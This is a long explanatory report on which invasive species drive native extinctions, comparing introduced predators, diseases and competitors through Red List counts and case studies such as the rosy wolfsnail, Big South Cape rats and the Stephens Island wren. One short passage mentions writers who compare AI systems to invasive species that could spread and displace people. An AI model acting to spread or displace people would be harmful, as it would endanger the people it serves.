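# Which invasive species drive native extinctions: predators, diseases and competitors

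## The question and the terms it needs

People have carried plants, animals and microbes around the world for thousands of years. They brought some deliberately, as crops, game or pets, and others by accident, in ballast water and wooden packing. Biologists call the minority that spread and do harm invasive species. Invasive species have contributed to many extinctions, especially on islands. Some kinds have repeatedly wiped out native species, while others have arrived in their thousands and, as far as anyone can tell, caused almost no extinctions.

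In New Zealand, 38 of the 91 native land bird species are extinct, compared with 3 of the more than 2,000 native plant species. Sax and Gaines gave both figures in *Species Invasions and Extinction* (2008) and found the rarity of plant extinctions hard to explain, since people have brought thousands of foreign plants to the world's islands. Zimmer (2008) reported in the *New York Times* that 2,069 introduced plants had naturalised in New Zealand alone, meaning that they had formed populations that sustain themselves without help. The country has about as many native plant species.

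Newer counts change the numbers, but on any of these counts New Zealand has lost roughly two in five of its land birds and about two in a thousand of its plants. Wood (2022), in *Post-settlement extinction rates for the New Zealand avifauna*, used the latest national checklist to count the birds that bred in the region when people first settled there in the thirteenth century. Of 124 land bird species, 51 have died out. Without the Chatham Islands, an isolated group with many birds of its own, the count is 42 of 109, and with both the Chathams and seabirds it is 56 of 171. Earlier estimates ranged from about 24 to 50 per cent, largely because researchers drew the boundaries of New Zealand differently or counted different sets of birds. For plants, de Lange, Gosden and colleagues (2024), in *Conservation status of vascular plants in Aotearoa New Zealand, 2023*, listed 6 of 2,844 native taxa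 as extinct. A taxon is any unit that botanists tell apart, including subspecies, and 339 of these have no formal description or name, so the 6 is not quite comparable with the older count of 3.

Rats, cats and stoats ate New Zealand's birds, while its plants mostly faced competition from other plants, but this difference is not the only possible explanation for the figures. Te Papa, the national museum, attributes the bird losses before European contact to hunting and habitat loss as well as to the Pacific rat, which Māori settlers brought. It counts 35 species lost after Polynesian settlement and 16 more after 1800, when cats, stoats, ferrets and two more species of rat had begun to arrive. Plants also differ from birds in how they are harmed. Te Ara, New Zealand's online encyclopedia, notes that a browsed plant may go on breeding, and that a fire stays in one district whereas a predator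 can travel widely and follow its prey by scent.

The two figures therefore compare different victims as well as different invaders. Two observations suggest that the kind of invader matters, and not only the fragility of birds. Sax and Gaines note that most introduced birds on islands established themselves after the native birds they might have competed with had already gone, driven out largely by introduced mammals and human hunters. Plants also suffer badly from some invaders. New Zealand's Department of Conservation reports serious declines in several native myrtles from myrtle rust, an introduced fungal disease, and warns that one of them, ramarama, may disappear from parts of the country.

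### Native, endemic, alien and invasive

A native species is one that reached a place without human help. An endemic species is a native species found only in that place, such as a single island or lake. If an endemic species dies out there, it is extinct, because it has no population elsewhere. Te Papa counts about 206 bird species breeding in New Zealand today, of which 94 are endemic, 76 are native but also live elsewhere, and 37 are introduced.

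An alien species is one that people have moved, on purpose or by accident, to a place it did not reach by itself. The definition depends on how a species arrived, not when. The pūkeko, a large blue swamphen, counts as native to New Zealand because it flew there, even though it seems to have arrived after the first human settlers.

*Scientists' warning on invasive alien species* (Pyšek, Hulme and colleagues, 2020) describes two meanings of "invasive" in the literature. Many ecologists use it for any alien species that spreads rapidly and far from where people released it. Others reserve it for alien species that harm the environment, the economy or human health. The World Trade Organization uses the word in this narrower sense, and so do the Convention on Biological Diversity and the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN). The choice makes little difference for extinctions,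 since an invader that has helped to eliminate a native species has usually both spread and caused harm. Combining the two meanings gives a useful definition, in which an invasive species is an alien that spreads and harms native species, people or their economy. Most alien species are not invasive. Pyšek and colleagues estimate that about 14,000 plant species have established alien populations somewhere in the world, and that about 2,500 are invasive.

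### How an invader does harm

The most direct way an invasive species can harm a native one is by eating it. A pet cat that catches a songbird in Auckland is an introduced predator, and so is a possum that strips the leaves from a native tree, though it does its damage more slowly.

Invaders can also harm native species by infecting them. Pyšek and colleagues single out several pathogens for their effects on new hosts, including the fungus behind Dutch elm disease, which has emptied many European streets and hedgerows of elms. Diseases are especially dangerous when they have a reservoir host, a species that carries the disease without dying out from it and so keeps infecting others. Without one, a disease that kills most of its victims may run short of hosts before it infects them all.

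Competition comes in two forms. In resource competition, the invader uses up something that the native also needs. A flock of European starlings can empty a garden feeder in Ohio before the local birds get much of the food, even if the starlings never meet them. In interference competition, the invader keeps its rival away from the resource, for instance by fighting or poisoning it. House sparrows do this in North America when they take over a nest box and drive out the bluebirds.

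Some invasive species harm native ones indirectly, through a third species. On an Australian farm, introduced rabbits feed more foxes than native prey alone could support, and those foxes also kill ground-nesting birds. Ecologists call this apparent competition because one prey species thrives while the other declines, as if they were competing for food, though they need only share an enemy. Hyperpredation is the extreme case, in which abundant introduced prey keep predators so numerous that they wipe out the native prey. Predators that make their prey scarce usually go hungry and decline, but the foxes can live on rabbits even as the native prey disappears.

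Finally, an invader can change the habitat. Water hyacinth, a South American plant sold for garden ponds, spreads across still water in a floating mat that blocks light and, as it rots, uses up oxygen. Other invasive plants change the nutrients in the soil or how often the land burns. Pyšek and colleagues describe cases in which such changes suppress the natives and favour the invader, which then spreads and changes the habitat further, until the old state is difficult or impossible to restore.

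An invasive species can harm native species in more than one way. In Britain, the grey squirrel competes with the red squirrel for food and also carries a virus that kills red squirrels. Counts can also depend on how an author defines each category. Sax and Gaines include human hunting and infectious disease under "predation", which is much broader than the everyday meaning, though they report that their pattern holds when they restrict the term to animals that eat other animals.

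### What counts as extinct

A species is extinct when no living individual remains anywhere. It is locally extinct when it has disappeared from one area but survives elsewhere. The kākāpō, a flightless parrot, and the little spotted kiwi live only in populations that conservationists have moved to new sites, so Wood treated them as extinct throughout their former range but surviving in New Zealand as a whole. The distinction can change a total considerably. Wood found 62 bird species missing from the three main islands, but 46 when the count included smaller offshore islands, where some of those birds still live.

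A functionally extinct species is still alive, but its members are too few or too small to play their former part in the ecosystem. An example is a forest tree that survives only as shoots from old roots, which die back before they can grow tall or set seed. The animals that lived on its nuts have lost them almost as completely as if the tree were extinct.

The main register of extinctions is the IUCN Red List, which sorts species by their risk of dying out, from Least Concern to Extinct. Akçakaya, Milner-Gulland and colleagues (2026), in *Three decades of classifying threatened species*, trace it to lists IUCN began compiling in the early 1960s. IUCN adopted numerical criteria in 1994, and their current version dates from 2001. As of 2025, the Red List covered 172,620 species, of which 48,646 were threatened. Coverage is uneven. Only a tiny fraction of insects, their relatives and fungi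 have been assessed, so an invader could wipe out many unassessed beetle species without adding any to the Extinct category.

Under the rules in IUCN (2012), a species is Extinct when there is "no reasonable doubt that the last individual has died". Assessors may presume this when exhaustive surveys have failed to find the species. The surveys must cover its known and expected habitat throughout its historic range, at the right times of day and year, and over a period that suits its life cycle. A species that survives only in captivity, in cultivation or in populations well outside its past range is classed as Extinct in the Wild. Since 2008 assessors have also been able to mark a critically endangered species as "possibly extinct". Since 2019 the guidelines have allowed them to infer extinction from the threats a species faced together with the dates of past sightings and searches.

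Such caution delays declarations of extinction. The slender-billed curlew, a migratory wader that bred in western Siberia, went missing in 1995, according to the web article *IUCN Red List 2025*, and IUCN declared it extinct in October 2025. The same update added the Christmas Island shrew, The Wildlife Society reported. A low number of recorded extinctions can therefore mean that few species have died out, or that declarations lag some decades behind extinctions. Sax and Gaines favour the first explanation for New Zealand's plants, because the historical and fossil records there are both good and both show few losses.

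The Red List has no category for functional extinction. Akçakaya and colleagues acknowledge that a species can be listed as Least Concern although it is severely depleted compared with its distant past, because the Red List measures present risk. If an invader reduces a native species to a remnant that persists, the count of extinctions does not change.

### Attribution, and the claim about competitors

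Red List entries also give the presumed causes of an extinction. Attribution, the judgement that a given cause contributed, rests on weaker evidence than the judgement that the species has gone. Sax and Gaines note that several causes usually act together and that biologists have followed very few species closely from the start of the decline to the last death, so some of the listed causes are informed guesswork. They considered those listed for plant extinctions too speculative to analyse. An invader may also be what ecologists call a passenger, a species that moves in because something else, such as forest loss, has already damaged the natives, rather than a driver, which itself causes the decline.

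Adams mistletoe, the best known of the four plants that Te Ara counts as extinct in New Zealand, died out for several reasons. Its habitat shrank, the birds that pollinated it and spread its seeds disappeared, introduced possums ate it, and plant enthusiasts collected too much of it. No one can say precisely how much each cause contributed, and whatever removed the birds also harmed the mistletoe indirectly. Te Ara does not list a competing plant among the causes.

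This report examines the finding that introduced predators and diseases have driven many native species extinct, while introduced competitors have seldom done so. Pyšek and colleagues, a group of 23 invasion biologists, conclude from observational evidence that introduced predators are far more likely than introduced competitors to cause an extinction. Sax and Gaines examined the Red List entries for land vertebrates and found none that listed competition as the only cause, although some listed it alongside other causes.

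People state this finding in a strong form, that competitors do not cause extinctions, and a weak form, that they rarely cause extinctions alone. A single well-documented counterexample would refute the strong form. The weak form allows for a competitor to weaken a species that a predator, a disease or a drought then drives extinct. New Zealand's subalpine daisies may be moving towards this kind of extinction. The Department of Conservation reports that weeds are invading their habitat as the climate warms and drought becomes a greater problem, and the daisies already grow near the tops of mountains, with little room to move higher.

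The Red List entries fit the weak form well but cannot establish the strong one. They never give competition as the sole cause of an extinction, but their attributions are partly conjectural, so this does not show that it never was. Both forms also describe only past extinctions. Sax and Gaines ask whether island plants carry an extinction debt, meaning that past changes have already made some future extinctions inevitable. According to Te Ara, New Zealand can expect to lose more plants in the long term unless people intervene.

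Some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence compare AI systems to invasive species because the systems might spread and displace people. How alarming this comparison is depends partly on whether the systems would resemble predators, which attack, or competitors, which use up what others need.

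## What the counts of recorded extinctions show

### Predation and competition compared

Sax and Gaines made the most direct comparison of predation with competition. In November 2007 they downloaded the Red List accounts of all 785 species then classed as extinct, and searched the accounts of the 258 land vertebrates (birds, mammals, reptiles and amphibians) for causes of extinction. The accounts gave a cause for 204 of these species, and an alien species was among the causes for 100 of those 204.

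Of these 100 accounts, 31 list predation alone, 67 list predation with some other factor, and 18 list competition, always with some other factor. Only 2 accounts omit predation, so at least 16 of the 18 that list competition must also list predation. The Red List therefore named competition without predation for at most two land vertebrates, and any such species also had another factor listed.

In these figures, "predation" includes hunting, disease, parasites and grazing. A flightless bird that sailors shot while rats ate its eggs would count as lost to predation alone. Sax and Gaines report the same pattern for carnivorous animals but give no separate figures for them.

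*Global Patterns and Drivers of Avian Extinctions* (Szabo, Khwaja and colleagues, 2012) counts predation and disease separately for birds. It lists 141 species and 138 subspecies lost since 1500, including some that are probably extinct but not confirmed. Invasive species contributed to the loss of 82 of the species and 70 of the subspecies, 152 in all. Predation played a part in 117 of these cases (about 77 per cent), habitat degradation in 31, disease in 29 and competition in 6 (about 4 per cent). The figures overlap because an invader can harm a bird in several ways. Disease was involved almost five times as often as competition, so competition ranks well below disease even when predation is counted separately.

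Tim Doherty and his co-authors (2016) counted only species harmed by introduced predatory mammals. The 30 predators they list include cats, rats, stoats, hedgehogs and brushtail possums. According to Deakin University's *Invasive predators major cause of species extinctions*, they combined the Red List with about 1,000 other references. They report in The Conversation's *Invasive predators are eating the world's animals to extinction* that these predators contributed to the extinction of 87 bird, 45 mammal and 10 reptile species, or 58 per cent of recent extinctions in those groups. Cats contributed to 63 of these extinctions and introduced rodents to 75. The study did not count competitors, so it does not show that they do less damage than predators.

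Doherty and his co-authors linked these predators to 142 extinctions and found that they harm another 596 threatened species, making 738 species in all. Island Conservation's *Invasive Predators Implicated in 738 Extinctions in 500 Years* wrongly reported all 738 as extinctions, in both its headline and its text. If 142 extinctions are 58 per cent of all recent bird, mammal and reptile extinctions on record, the total is only about 245.

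### The share that involves alien species

Ecologists have also disagreed about how many extinctions involve alien species. In *Are invasive species a major cause of extinctions?* (2004), Jessica Gurevitch and Dianna Padilla argued that much of the evidence was anecdotal or speculative and rested on limited observation. Miguel Clavero and Emili García-Berthou replied in *Invasive species are a leading cause of animal extinctions* (2005). They found causes for 170 of the 680 animal species then listed as extinct. Alien species were among the causes for 91 and the only cause for 34.

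Sax and Gaines attribute the disagreement mainly to the difficulty of establishing precise causes. The choice of denominator also matters, because those 91 species are 54 per cent of the extinct animals with a known cause but only 13 per cent of all the extinct animals on the list.

The same problem affects a larger count by Blackburn, Bellard and Ricciardi (2019), in *Alien versus native species as drivers of recent extinctions*. They took 935 species from the 2017 Red List, 782 animals and 153 plants, including some that are only possibly extinct or that survive in captivity. The entries named alien species as a cause for 300 of them, and as the only cause for 126. For 461 species, almost half, the entries named no cause. (A press text, University College London's *Alien species are primary cause of recent global extinctions* (2019), gives the total as 953, apparently by swapping two digits.)

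Invasive species contributed to 60 per cent of recorded extinctions and were the only driver of 16 per cent, according to a 2023 report by the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), which assesses research on nature for governments.

| Count | Species in the denominator | Aliens among the causes | Aliens the only cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clavero and García-Berthou | 170 extinct animals with a known cause | 54% | 20% |
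| Blackburn and co-authors | All 935 species | 32% | 13% |
| Blackburn and co-authors | The 474 species with a known cause | 63% | 27% |
| IPBES | Recorded global extinctions | 60% | 16% |

Dividing by all 935 species assumes that aliens played no part in any unexplained extinction, while dividing by the 474 assumes that the unexplained extinctions resemble the explained ones. Both assumptions are doubtful. Biologists can easily suspect rats when a bird vanished soon after rats reached its island, but they may have no likely cause for the loss of a snail known only from a few old shells. The true share could lie between the two figures or outside them.

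Whether alien species are the leading cause also depends on which groups a study includes. Bellard, Cassey and Blackburn (2016) studied plants, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals. They found that alien species were the second most common threat among extinct species overall, but the most common among extinct vertebrates. In the 2019 count, alien species were the most common threat for both animals and plants. Blackburn and his co-authors think the result changed partly because they added groups such as spiders and millipedes.

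The entries list a native species as a cause of only 28 of the 935 extinctions, and never as the only cause. For 19 of those 28, they also list an alien species. Being alien therefore seems to matter, but this comparison does not separate predators from competitors. For example, the 39 plant extinctions with aliens among their causes could include both plants that goats ate and plants that other plants crowded out.

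### Islands, continents and the present

Kristen Saban and John Wiens of the University of Arizona published the largest recent analysis of causes, *Unpacking the extinction crisis*, in 2025. They examined 912 plant and animal species that died out over the past 500 years, using data on almost two million species. Most of the 912 lived only on islands, Stolte (2025) reports for the university in *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows*. Island extinctions were most often related to invasive species, while habitat loss was the most important cause on continents.

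Mongabay's *A slowdown, not salvation* (2025) reports that nearly two-thirds of the 912 species were confined to islands, with almost a quarter of those in Hawaii. Three-quarters of the continental extinctions were in rivers and lakes. These proportions imply that fewer than a hundred plant and animal species are known to have died out on dry land on the continents.

Other recent studies also find that extinctions are concentrated on islands. In *Global patterns and drivers of extinction risk in island endemic terrestrial vertebrates*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that 236 of the 7,569 land vertebrate species endemic to islands (3.1 per cent) have gone extinct since 1500. Of the 24,296 species that live on continents, or on both continents and islands, 72 (0.3 per cent) have gone extinct. They linked the island losses mainly to invasive species and to hunting and other exploitation.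 In *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated*, Wiens and Saban (2025) found that 76 per cent of 102 extinct genera, or groups of related species, had lived only on islands.

Stolte lists competitors as well as predators among the causes of island extinctions, but the examples are rats, pigs and goats, all of which do much of their damage by eating native animals or plants. In *Insular threat associations within taxa worldwide*, biological invasions made up 79 per cent of the threats listed for extinct island invertebrates, 44 per cent of those for extinct island land vertebrates and 32 per cent of those for extinct island plants.

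Saban and Wiens found that extinction rates among plants, arthropods (insects, spiders, crustaceans and their relatives) and land vertebrates peaked about a century ago and have since declined. Extinctions linked to invasive species have become less frequent, while those linked to habitat loss have increased. Wiens attributes part of the decline to conservation work. Mongabay adds that people had already wiped out species in the most vulnerable places.

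Saban and Wiens compared past extinctions with the threats now facing about 163,000 species and found that past losses were a weak guide to which groups are now in danger. Most of the extinct species were molluscs and vertebrates that invasive species had wiped out on islands, but most species at risk today live on mainlands and are losing their habitat. Saban warned against treating the result as a reason to worry less, and said she did not think the full effects of biodiversity loss had appeared yet.

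Not every count shows a slowdown. Szabo and colleagues agree that bird extinctions on islands have declined since the early twentieth century, but when they included subspecies, they found that losses on continents had risen fast enough to push the overall rate up again from about 1950. Whether or not extinctions have slowed overall, the evidence that introduced predators cause them comes mostly from islands and from a period when island losses were unusually heavy. That evidence does not show that predators will be the main cause of future extinctions on continents.

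### The rosy wolfsnail

Molluscs make up a large part of the extinction record. Wiens and Saban found 989 extinct species on the Red List, and 28 per cent of them were gastropods, the group that includes snails and slugs. Birds made up 17 per cent. Many of the extinct snails disappeared after people introduced the rosy wolfsnail (*Euglandina rosea*), which hunts other snails by following their slime trails. Biologists now think the name covers several similar species.

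People spread the wolfsnail on purpose to control the giant African snail, which established itself in Hawaii in 1936 and soon became a farm pest. According to *Biological Control of Pest Non-Marine Molluscs*, government bodies and the sugar planters' association began looking for the pest's natural enemies in 1947. People introduced seventeen species of predatory snail to the Hawaiian Islands, and at least three established themselves, including the wolfsnail. People later released the wolfsnail in French Polynesia, on Tahiti in 1974 and on Moorea in 1977. These releases failed to control the giant African snail and were disastrous for the *Partula* tree snails, most species of which lived on only one island.

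*Extinction accounts* (Gerlach, 2026) reconstructs the loss of *Partula* snails on Tahiti and Moorea. Nobody monitored the wolfsnail at first. A 1980 survey found that it had moved beyond its release point on Moorea, and by 1982 it had spread widely. In 1986 biologists found *Partula* on Moorea only in a valley in the far south that the wolfsnail had not yet reached. Six months later *Partula* had disappeared from that valley too. By 1991 every *Partula* population on Tahiti and Moorea appeared to be extinct.

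On another island, Raiatea, surveyors compared valleys at different stages of the invasion. The valleys that the wolfsnail reached first had the fewest living tree snails, and the tree snails seemed to have disappeared within two years of its arrival. Gerlach estimates that wolfsnails at the density found there would eat at least 45,450 *Partula* per hectare each year, but a hectare had held at most 36,667 before the invasion.

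Collecting and invasive plants explain the decline less well. Islanders had collected *Partula* for necklaces since the nineteenth century, and in the early twentieth century the biologist Henry Crampton gathered some 400,000 snails of the *Partula* family. The snails still remained abundant until the wolfsnail came. They also coped fairly well when introduced plants invaded their habitat, because most of them eat a wide range of plant matter and do not depend on one host. Gerlach concludes that the wolfsnail alone caused the decline. Few attributions on the Red List are so well supported, since biologists knew these snails well beforehand and saw them disappear valley by valley.

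The wolfsnail's worldwide toll is less certain. In *Not Knowing, Not Recording, Not Listing*, Régnier, Fontaine and Bouchet (2009) counted 400 extinct mollusc species from oceanic islands, of which 234 had lived on islands where people introduced the wolfsnail. They judged it "highly probable" that the wolfsnail ultimately caused 134 of those 234 extinctions. Most of the others had died out before it arrived. Some of the 134 were Hawaiian snails that had already been declining for decades because of habitat destruction, shell collecting and other introduced predators. Blackburn and his co-authors later wrote that the wolfsnail was thought to be directly responsible for "at least 134" extinctions, a somewhat stronger claim than the original.

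Some of the tree snails have survived. IUCN's *More facts on molluscs* reported that 54 of 72 partulid species were extinct or extinct in the wild, so the total includes species that survive in captivity. Surveys since 1995 have also found wild populations of several *Partula* species, some on high ground and others in valleys where predators are still present. Gerlach thinks there are now too few predators to eliminate these populations.

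### What a count cannot show

Most of these counts record only whether assessors named a cause, not how much it contributed. Szabo and colleagues tried to grade the causes, calling a threat primary if it produced most of a bird's decline and secondary if it produced between 10 and 49 per cent. Their totals combine the two grades, so introduced predators may have caused only a tenth of the decline in some of the 117 birds counted as lost partly to them. The totals would also omit any competitor that caused less than a tenth of a bird's decline.

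The recorded causes of extinction come from expert judgement and seldom from experiment. For some of the older extinctions, Szabo and colleagues inferred the cause from what was harming other species in the same place, or from the order in which threats arrived. This risks circular reasoning, because biologists who expect rats to be the cause will name them more often, and a later count will then seem to confirm the expectation. Doherty's team acknowledged that most of its inferences rested on observation, not experiments. *Review of evidence that foxes and cats cause extinctions* (Wallach and Lundgren, 2025) challenges such attributions for Australian mammals.

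Any such bias probably overstates the role of predators, because competition is harder to see. A cat leaves a carcass with tooth marks, but an animal that starves leaves little sign of what ate its food. Even so, only a very large error would reverse the result. For competition to appear as often as predation in the bird figures, assessors would have to have missed it in more than a hundred cases.

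Many extinctions are missing from the record. Régnier and colleagues almost doubled the number of known mollusc extinctions by searching the literature and consulting experts for less than three months. They also found that some of the 313 molluscs the Red List classed as extinct were not. Collectors had rediscovered 27 alive, and 8 more belonged to species that still survive.

The gaps in the record may be largest where invaders have done the most harm. Hawaii had at least 750 known land snail species, and University of Hawaiʻi at Mānoa's *Island land snails' extinction rates as high as 80% or more* cites estimates that only 10 to 35 per cent survive. That would mean roughly 490 to 675 extinct snail species in Hawaii alone, compared with the 912 extinctions across all groups that Saban and Wiens analysed worldwide. The Red List also leaves out species lost before 1500. Szabo and colleagues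 cite an estimate that about 2,000 bird species disappeared from Pacific islands after people settled them, mostly before that date.

Adding the missing snails and birds to the record would probably strengthen the evidence that predators drive extinctions, because many of them lived on islands with introduced rats or other predators. The effect of a full arthropod record is harder to predict. Arthropods make up 77 per cent of known animal species, and introduced ants or beetles may have starved out native ones without anyone noticing.

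A fairer test would also divide the extinctions caused by predators and by competitors by the number of each that people have introduced. None of these counts does so, but the figures for birds give a rough idea. Pyšek and colleagues report that people introduced 971 bird species to new places between 1500 and 2000, and that 37 per cent became established. Many of these roughly 360 species must use some of the same food or nest sites as native birds, but Szabo and colleagues found competition from invaders of any kind among the causes of only six bird losses.

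## Rats and cats on islands

### Big South Cape Island

Biologists have watched very few of the extinctions they blame on rats or cats. They did watch one on Big South Cape Island (Taukihepa), which covers about ten square kilometres and lies 1.5 kilometres off Stewart Island in the far south of New Zealand. Māori families have visited it every autumn for several hundred years to harvest muttonbirds, the chicks of a burrowing seabird called the sooty shearwater. The island had no resident rats and still had birds that had disappeared from most of the country.

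In *The legacy of Big South Cape*, Bell, Bell and Merton (2016) describe how rats reached the island and what followed. Two of them, Brian Bell and Don Merton, had surveyed the island for New Zealand's Wildlife Service in April 1961. They found no rats and saw large numbers of greater short-tailed bats in a cave.

Ship rats (*Rattus rattus*, also called black rats) probably came ashore from a fishing boat in 1963 or shortly before. In May 1963 a muttonbirder noticed rat damage to the potatoes in his hut. When the families came back in early 1964, rats had eaten their stores and stripped the wallpaper as high as they could reach to get at the paste behind it. Brian Bell landed that April and found that most of the birds had already gone from the northern half of the island. By August and September most of the island was silent. Robins and fernbirds had died out, and bellbirds and saddlebacks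 (black songbirds with a chestnut back) survived only at the southern end. The rats had also eaten some plants down to the base, and the forest floor had no seedlings.

The Wildlife Service tried to move the rarest birds to smaller islands without rats. It released 36 saddlebacks on two of these islands, which saved the South Island subspecies from extinction. The other rescues failed. The team caught three Stewart Island snipe, but one escaped and two died in captivity. Bush wrens were small enough to slip through the nets, but the team caught nine and released the six survivors on Kaimohu Island. According to the British Ornithologists' Union, visitors saw two wrens there in 1972 and none in 1977, and the species is now extinct. Nobody tried to move the bats, because zoologists did not yet recognise them as a separate species. The last official sighting of the bats was in 1965. A detector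 on a nearby island picked up unusual bat calls in 1999, but later surveys found nothing.

The island therefore lost its snipe, its wren and almost certainly its bat within a few years of the rats' arrival. The rats were only partly responsible for the loss of the snipe. People had introduced the weka, a large flightless rail, in the 1920s, and it had already reduced the snipe to a few birds at the top of the island. Other native birds coped well with the rats, and tūī and tomtits seemed more common after the invasion.

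Many biologists of the time doubted that rats could cause extinctions. Sir Robert Falla, who chaired New Zealand's Nature Conservation Council, opposed early efforts to poison the rats because he expected them to reach a balance with the birds. Leading scientists attributed the country's bird losses mainly to habitat destruction. It was hard to prove them wrong on the mainland, where settlers had cleared forest while rats were spreading through it. But nobody had cleared the forest on Big South Cape. Naturalists had recorded the birds there beforehand, and the birds disappeared first from the north and last from the south, as one would expect if something were spreading across the island.

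At a symposium on rodents in 1976, many eminent ecologists still did not accept that rats had caused the extinctions. Falla noted that an expedition had trapped a single rat on the island in 1955, which suggested that rats had lived there for years before the birds declined. Bell and colleagues reply that visitors in 1956 and 1961 found no rats, so the 1955 rat probably left no descendants. Bell and Merton were parties to this dispute, but the dates support their view. If Falla were right, rats would have lived on the island unnoticed for eight years and then overrun it in about one.

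### The Stephens Island wren

The best-known story of an extinction by an introduced predator is about a tiny flightless wren on Stephens Island, in New Zealand's Cook Strait. Galbreath and Brown (2004), in *The tale of the lighthouse-keeper's cat*, checked lighthouse records, museum labels and the letters of bird dealers, and found that the island had many cats and that the wren took longer to die out than legend has it. In the legend, a lighthouse keeper's cat brought in the first known specimens in 1894 and then killed all the rest by itself.

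Stephens Island covers 1.5 square kilometres. In the early 1890s it had forest and no introduced mammals, and observers reliably recorded 25 species of native land bird there, according to Medway's *The land bird fauna of Stephens Island, New Zealand* (2004). The two most common were the saddleback and the piopio, a thrush-like bird, and Medway estimates that there were about 1,000 of each. The island also had the last Lyall's wrens, a species that had once lived across New Zealand. The wren had disappeared from the two main islands, probably before Europeans arrived, and New Zealand Birds Online's *Lyall's wren* attributes this to Pacific rats.

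The lighthouse opened in January 1894 with three keepers and their families. A builder later recalled that there were no cats during construction. Galbreath and Brown think a pregnant cat landed early in 1894, possibly in February, though they call the evidence for that date very tenuous. That year, a cat brought about ten wrens to a keeper's house, and David Lyall, an assistant keeper with an interest in natural history, preserved them. Nine went to Walter Rothschild, an English collector, who named the species *Traversia lyalli*.

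By about February 1895, Lyall was writing that the cats had gone wild and were "making sad havoc among all the birds". A Christchurch newspaper suggested in March that the wren was already extinct, but this may have been premature. Two to four more specimens reached collectors by August 1895, and two or three others followed, possibly as late as 1899. Some of these may have been caught earlier and sold late. Fifteen specimens survive in museums.

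The cats also killed other birds on Stephens Island. Henry Travers, a dealer who visited the island several times, reported in 1898 that the piopio and saddleback had gone, and in 1903 that no native land birds were left. The Stephens Island piopio was an endemic subspecies, so it is now extinct, but the island's saddleback subspecies survived on Big South Cape. Meanwhile, one principal keeper shot more than a hundred cats in his first eight months and thought they were as plentiful as ever. By 1912 the keepers' tally had passed 700.

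Forest clearing, which some ornithologists have blamed instead, fits the dates poorly. The piopio and saddleback had gone by the end of 1898, yet a German naturalist who stayed on the island that October and November found dense vegetation about three metres tall reaching to the cliffs. Collecting, which some ornithologists have also blamed, is a weak explanation for the loss of the wren. Travers and three boatmen searched the island in February 1895 and found none, and a cat could plausibly have caught every known specimen.

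Travers's testimony is harder to trust because he profited from the wren's rarity. In November 1895, after declaring the species extinct, he asked at least £50 each for two specimens, although he billed Rothschild only £5 for another the next month. Galbreath and Brown distrust much of what he wrote about his dealings. But Lyall's letter also blames the cats, and the keepers' official reports record how many there were.

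### How a few animals can eliminate a species

Rats search burrows and crevices for food, mostly at night, and eat eggs, chicks and adult birds. The loss of an adult usually matters most, because a pair that loses an egg may breed again the next year. Large size gives birds only limited protection. Pacific rats, which weigh about 65 grams, have preyed on adult Laysan albatrosses weighing nearly three kilograms.

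Cats also eat a wide range of animals, and ground-feeding birds are especially easy for them to catch. The piopio hopped about the forest floor looking for worms and grubs. The Stephens Island wren could not fly, and the few people who saw one alive said it ran around the rocks like a mouse. Many island species have lost defences that their ancestors had against mammals. Szabo and colleagues found that the New Zealand wrens, the family that includes the Stephens Island wren and the bush wren, have lost more than half of their species and subspecies since 1500.

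An invasion can start from a few animals because their numbers grow quickly when food is plentiful and enemies are scarce. On Big South Cape, the ship rats met no other rodents and few predators. On Stephens Island, a mother cat and four kittens would have become about 400 cats in four years if their numbers had tripled each year. Even twenty cats that each caught only one piopio a week would have killed 1,040 in a year, roughly the whole population before breeding.

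Rats and cats can live on other food when a native species becomes scarce. Rats eat plants and other animals while seabirds are away at sea, and are still there when the birds return to nest. Cats on many islands can live on introduced mice or rabbits while they kill the last of a native bird species.

### What the global reviews found

Medina, Bonnaud and colleagues (2011) searched published and unpublished reports for *A global review of the impacts of invasive cats*, the largest review of cats on islands. They found 229 cases of harm, each involving one native species or subspecies on one island. The cases came from at least 120 islands and involved 123 kinds of bird, 27 of mammal and 25 of reptile, all threatened or extinct.

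In 69 per cent of the cases, cats acted together with other causes. In 14 per cent, the original reports attributed the complete loss of the native species from the island to cats. More than three-quarters of the islands also had other introduced predators, such as rats, dogs or mongooses, which makes the effect of cats hard to isolate. Cats did more damage to species found only on islands than to species that also live on continents. Island size made no significant difference.

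Medina and colleagues included only reports of harm to threatened or extinct species, so their review cannot show how often native species live alongside cats without harm. Their best-known figure is that cats contributed to 33 of the 238 bird, mammal and reptile extinctions then on the Red List, or 14 per cent. However, by their own breakdown, 15 of the 33 were subspecies, while the 238 seem to be full species. Counting only the other 18 would lower the share to about 8 per cent.

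However, the review left out Australia and the two largest islands of New Zealand, and could count only extinctions for which someone had reported the harm. *Population impacts of free ranging domestic cats on mainland vertebrates* (Loss and Marra, 2017) gives a share of 26 per cent, taken from the later count by Doherty and his co-authors. The lower figures come from a narrower search, so they do not show that the higher one is wrong.

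*Severity of the Effects of Invasive Rats on Seabirds* (Jones, Tershy and colleagues, 2008) reviewed 94 studies covering 75 seabird species on 61 islands or island chains. It converted each result into the share of the local seabird population that rats had affected, which averaged 35%. Storm petrels, which are small and nest in burrows or crevices, fared worst, and rats had wiped out four of the eight storm petrel populations in the studies. Across all the seabirds, the review found ten local extinctions.

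Burrow-nesting birds suffered more than birds that nest on open ground, which are often larger and defend their nests. Ship rats affected 48 per cent of the local population on average, compared with 24 per cent for Norway rats and 20 per cent for Pacific rats, but these differences were not statistically significant. The averages are rough because researchers in 69 of the 94 studies had seen signs of predation but had not measured its effect on the population, and Jones and colleagues had to assign many of the scores themselves. Only 11 studies used experiments, such as comparing nests before and after rat control.

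The averages may also be too low, because rats probably eliminated the most vulnerable colonies before anyone studied them. Many seabird species can survive the loss of a colony because they nest on several islands, and of the 328 species that biologists recognised in 2006, only 5 were thought to be extinct. A land bird confined to one island has no population elsewhere, so it goes extinct if rats eliminate it there.

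The same rats and cats do more harm on some islands than on others. *Past and estimated future impact of invasive alien mammals*, which modelled the loss of native animals from islands worldwide, found that the risk to an animal depends on its kind, whether it can fly, the island's size and rainfall, whether people live there, and which mammals people have introduced. The model predicts that removing or controlling the introduced mammals would halve the risk to highly threatened birds and mammals on small, dry islands, but might do little on large, wet ones.

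### What happened when people removed the predators

Most of the evidence in these reviews comes from places where a predator was present and native species were declining. Removing the predator is a better test of cause, because if lost habitat or hunting were keeping a bird rare, killing the rats should make little difference.

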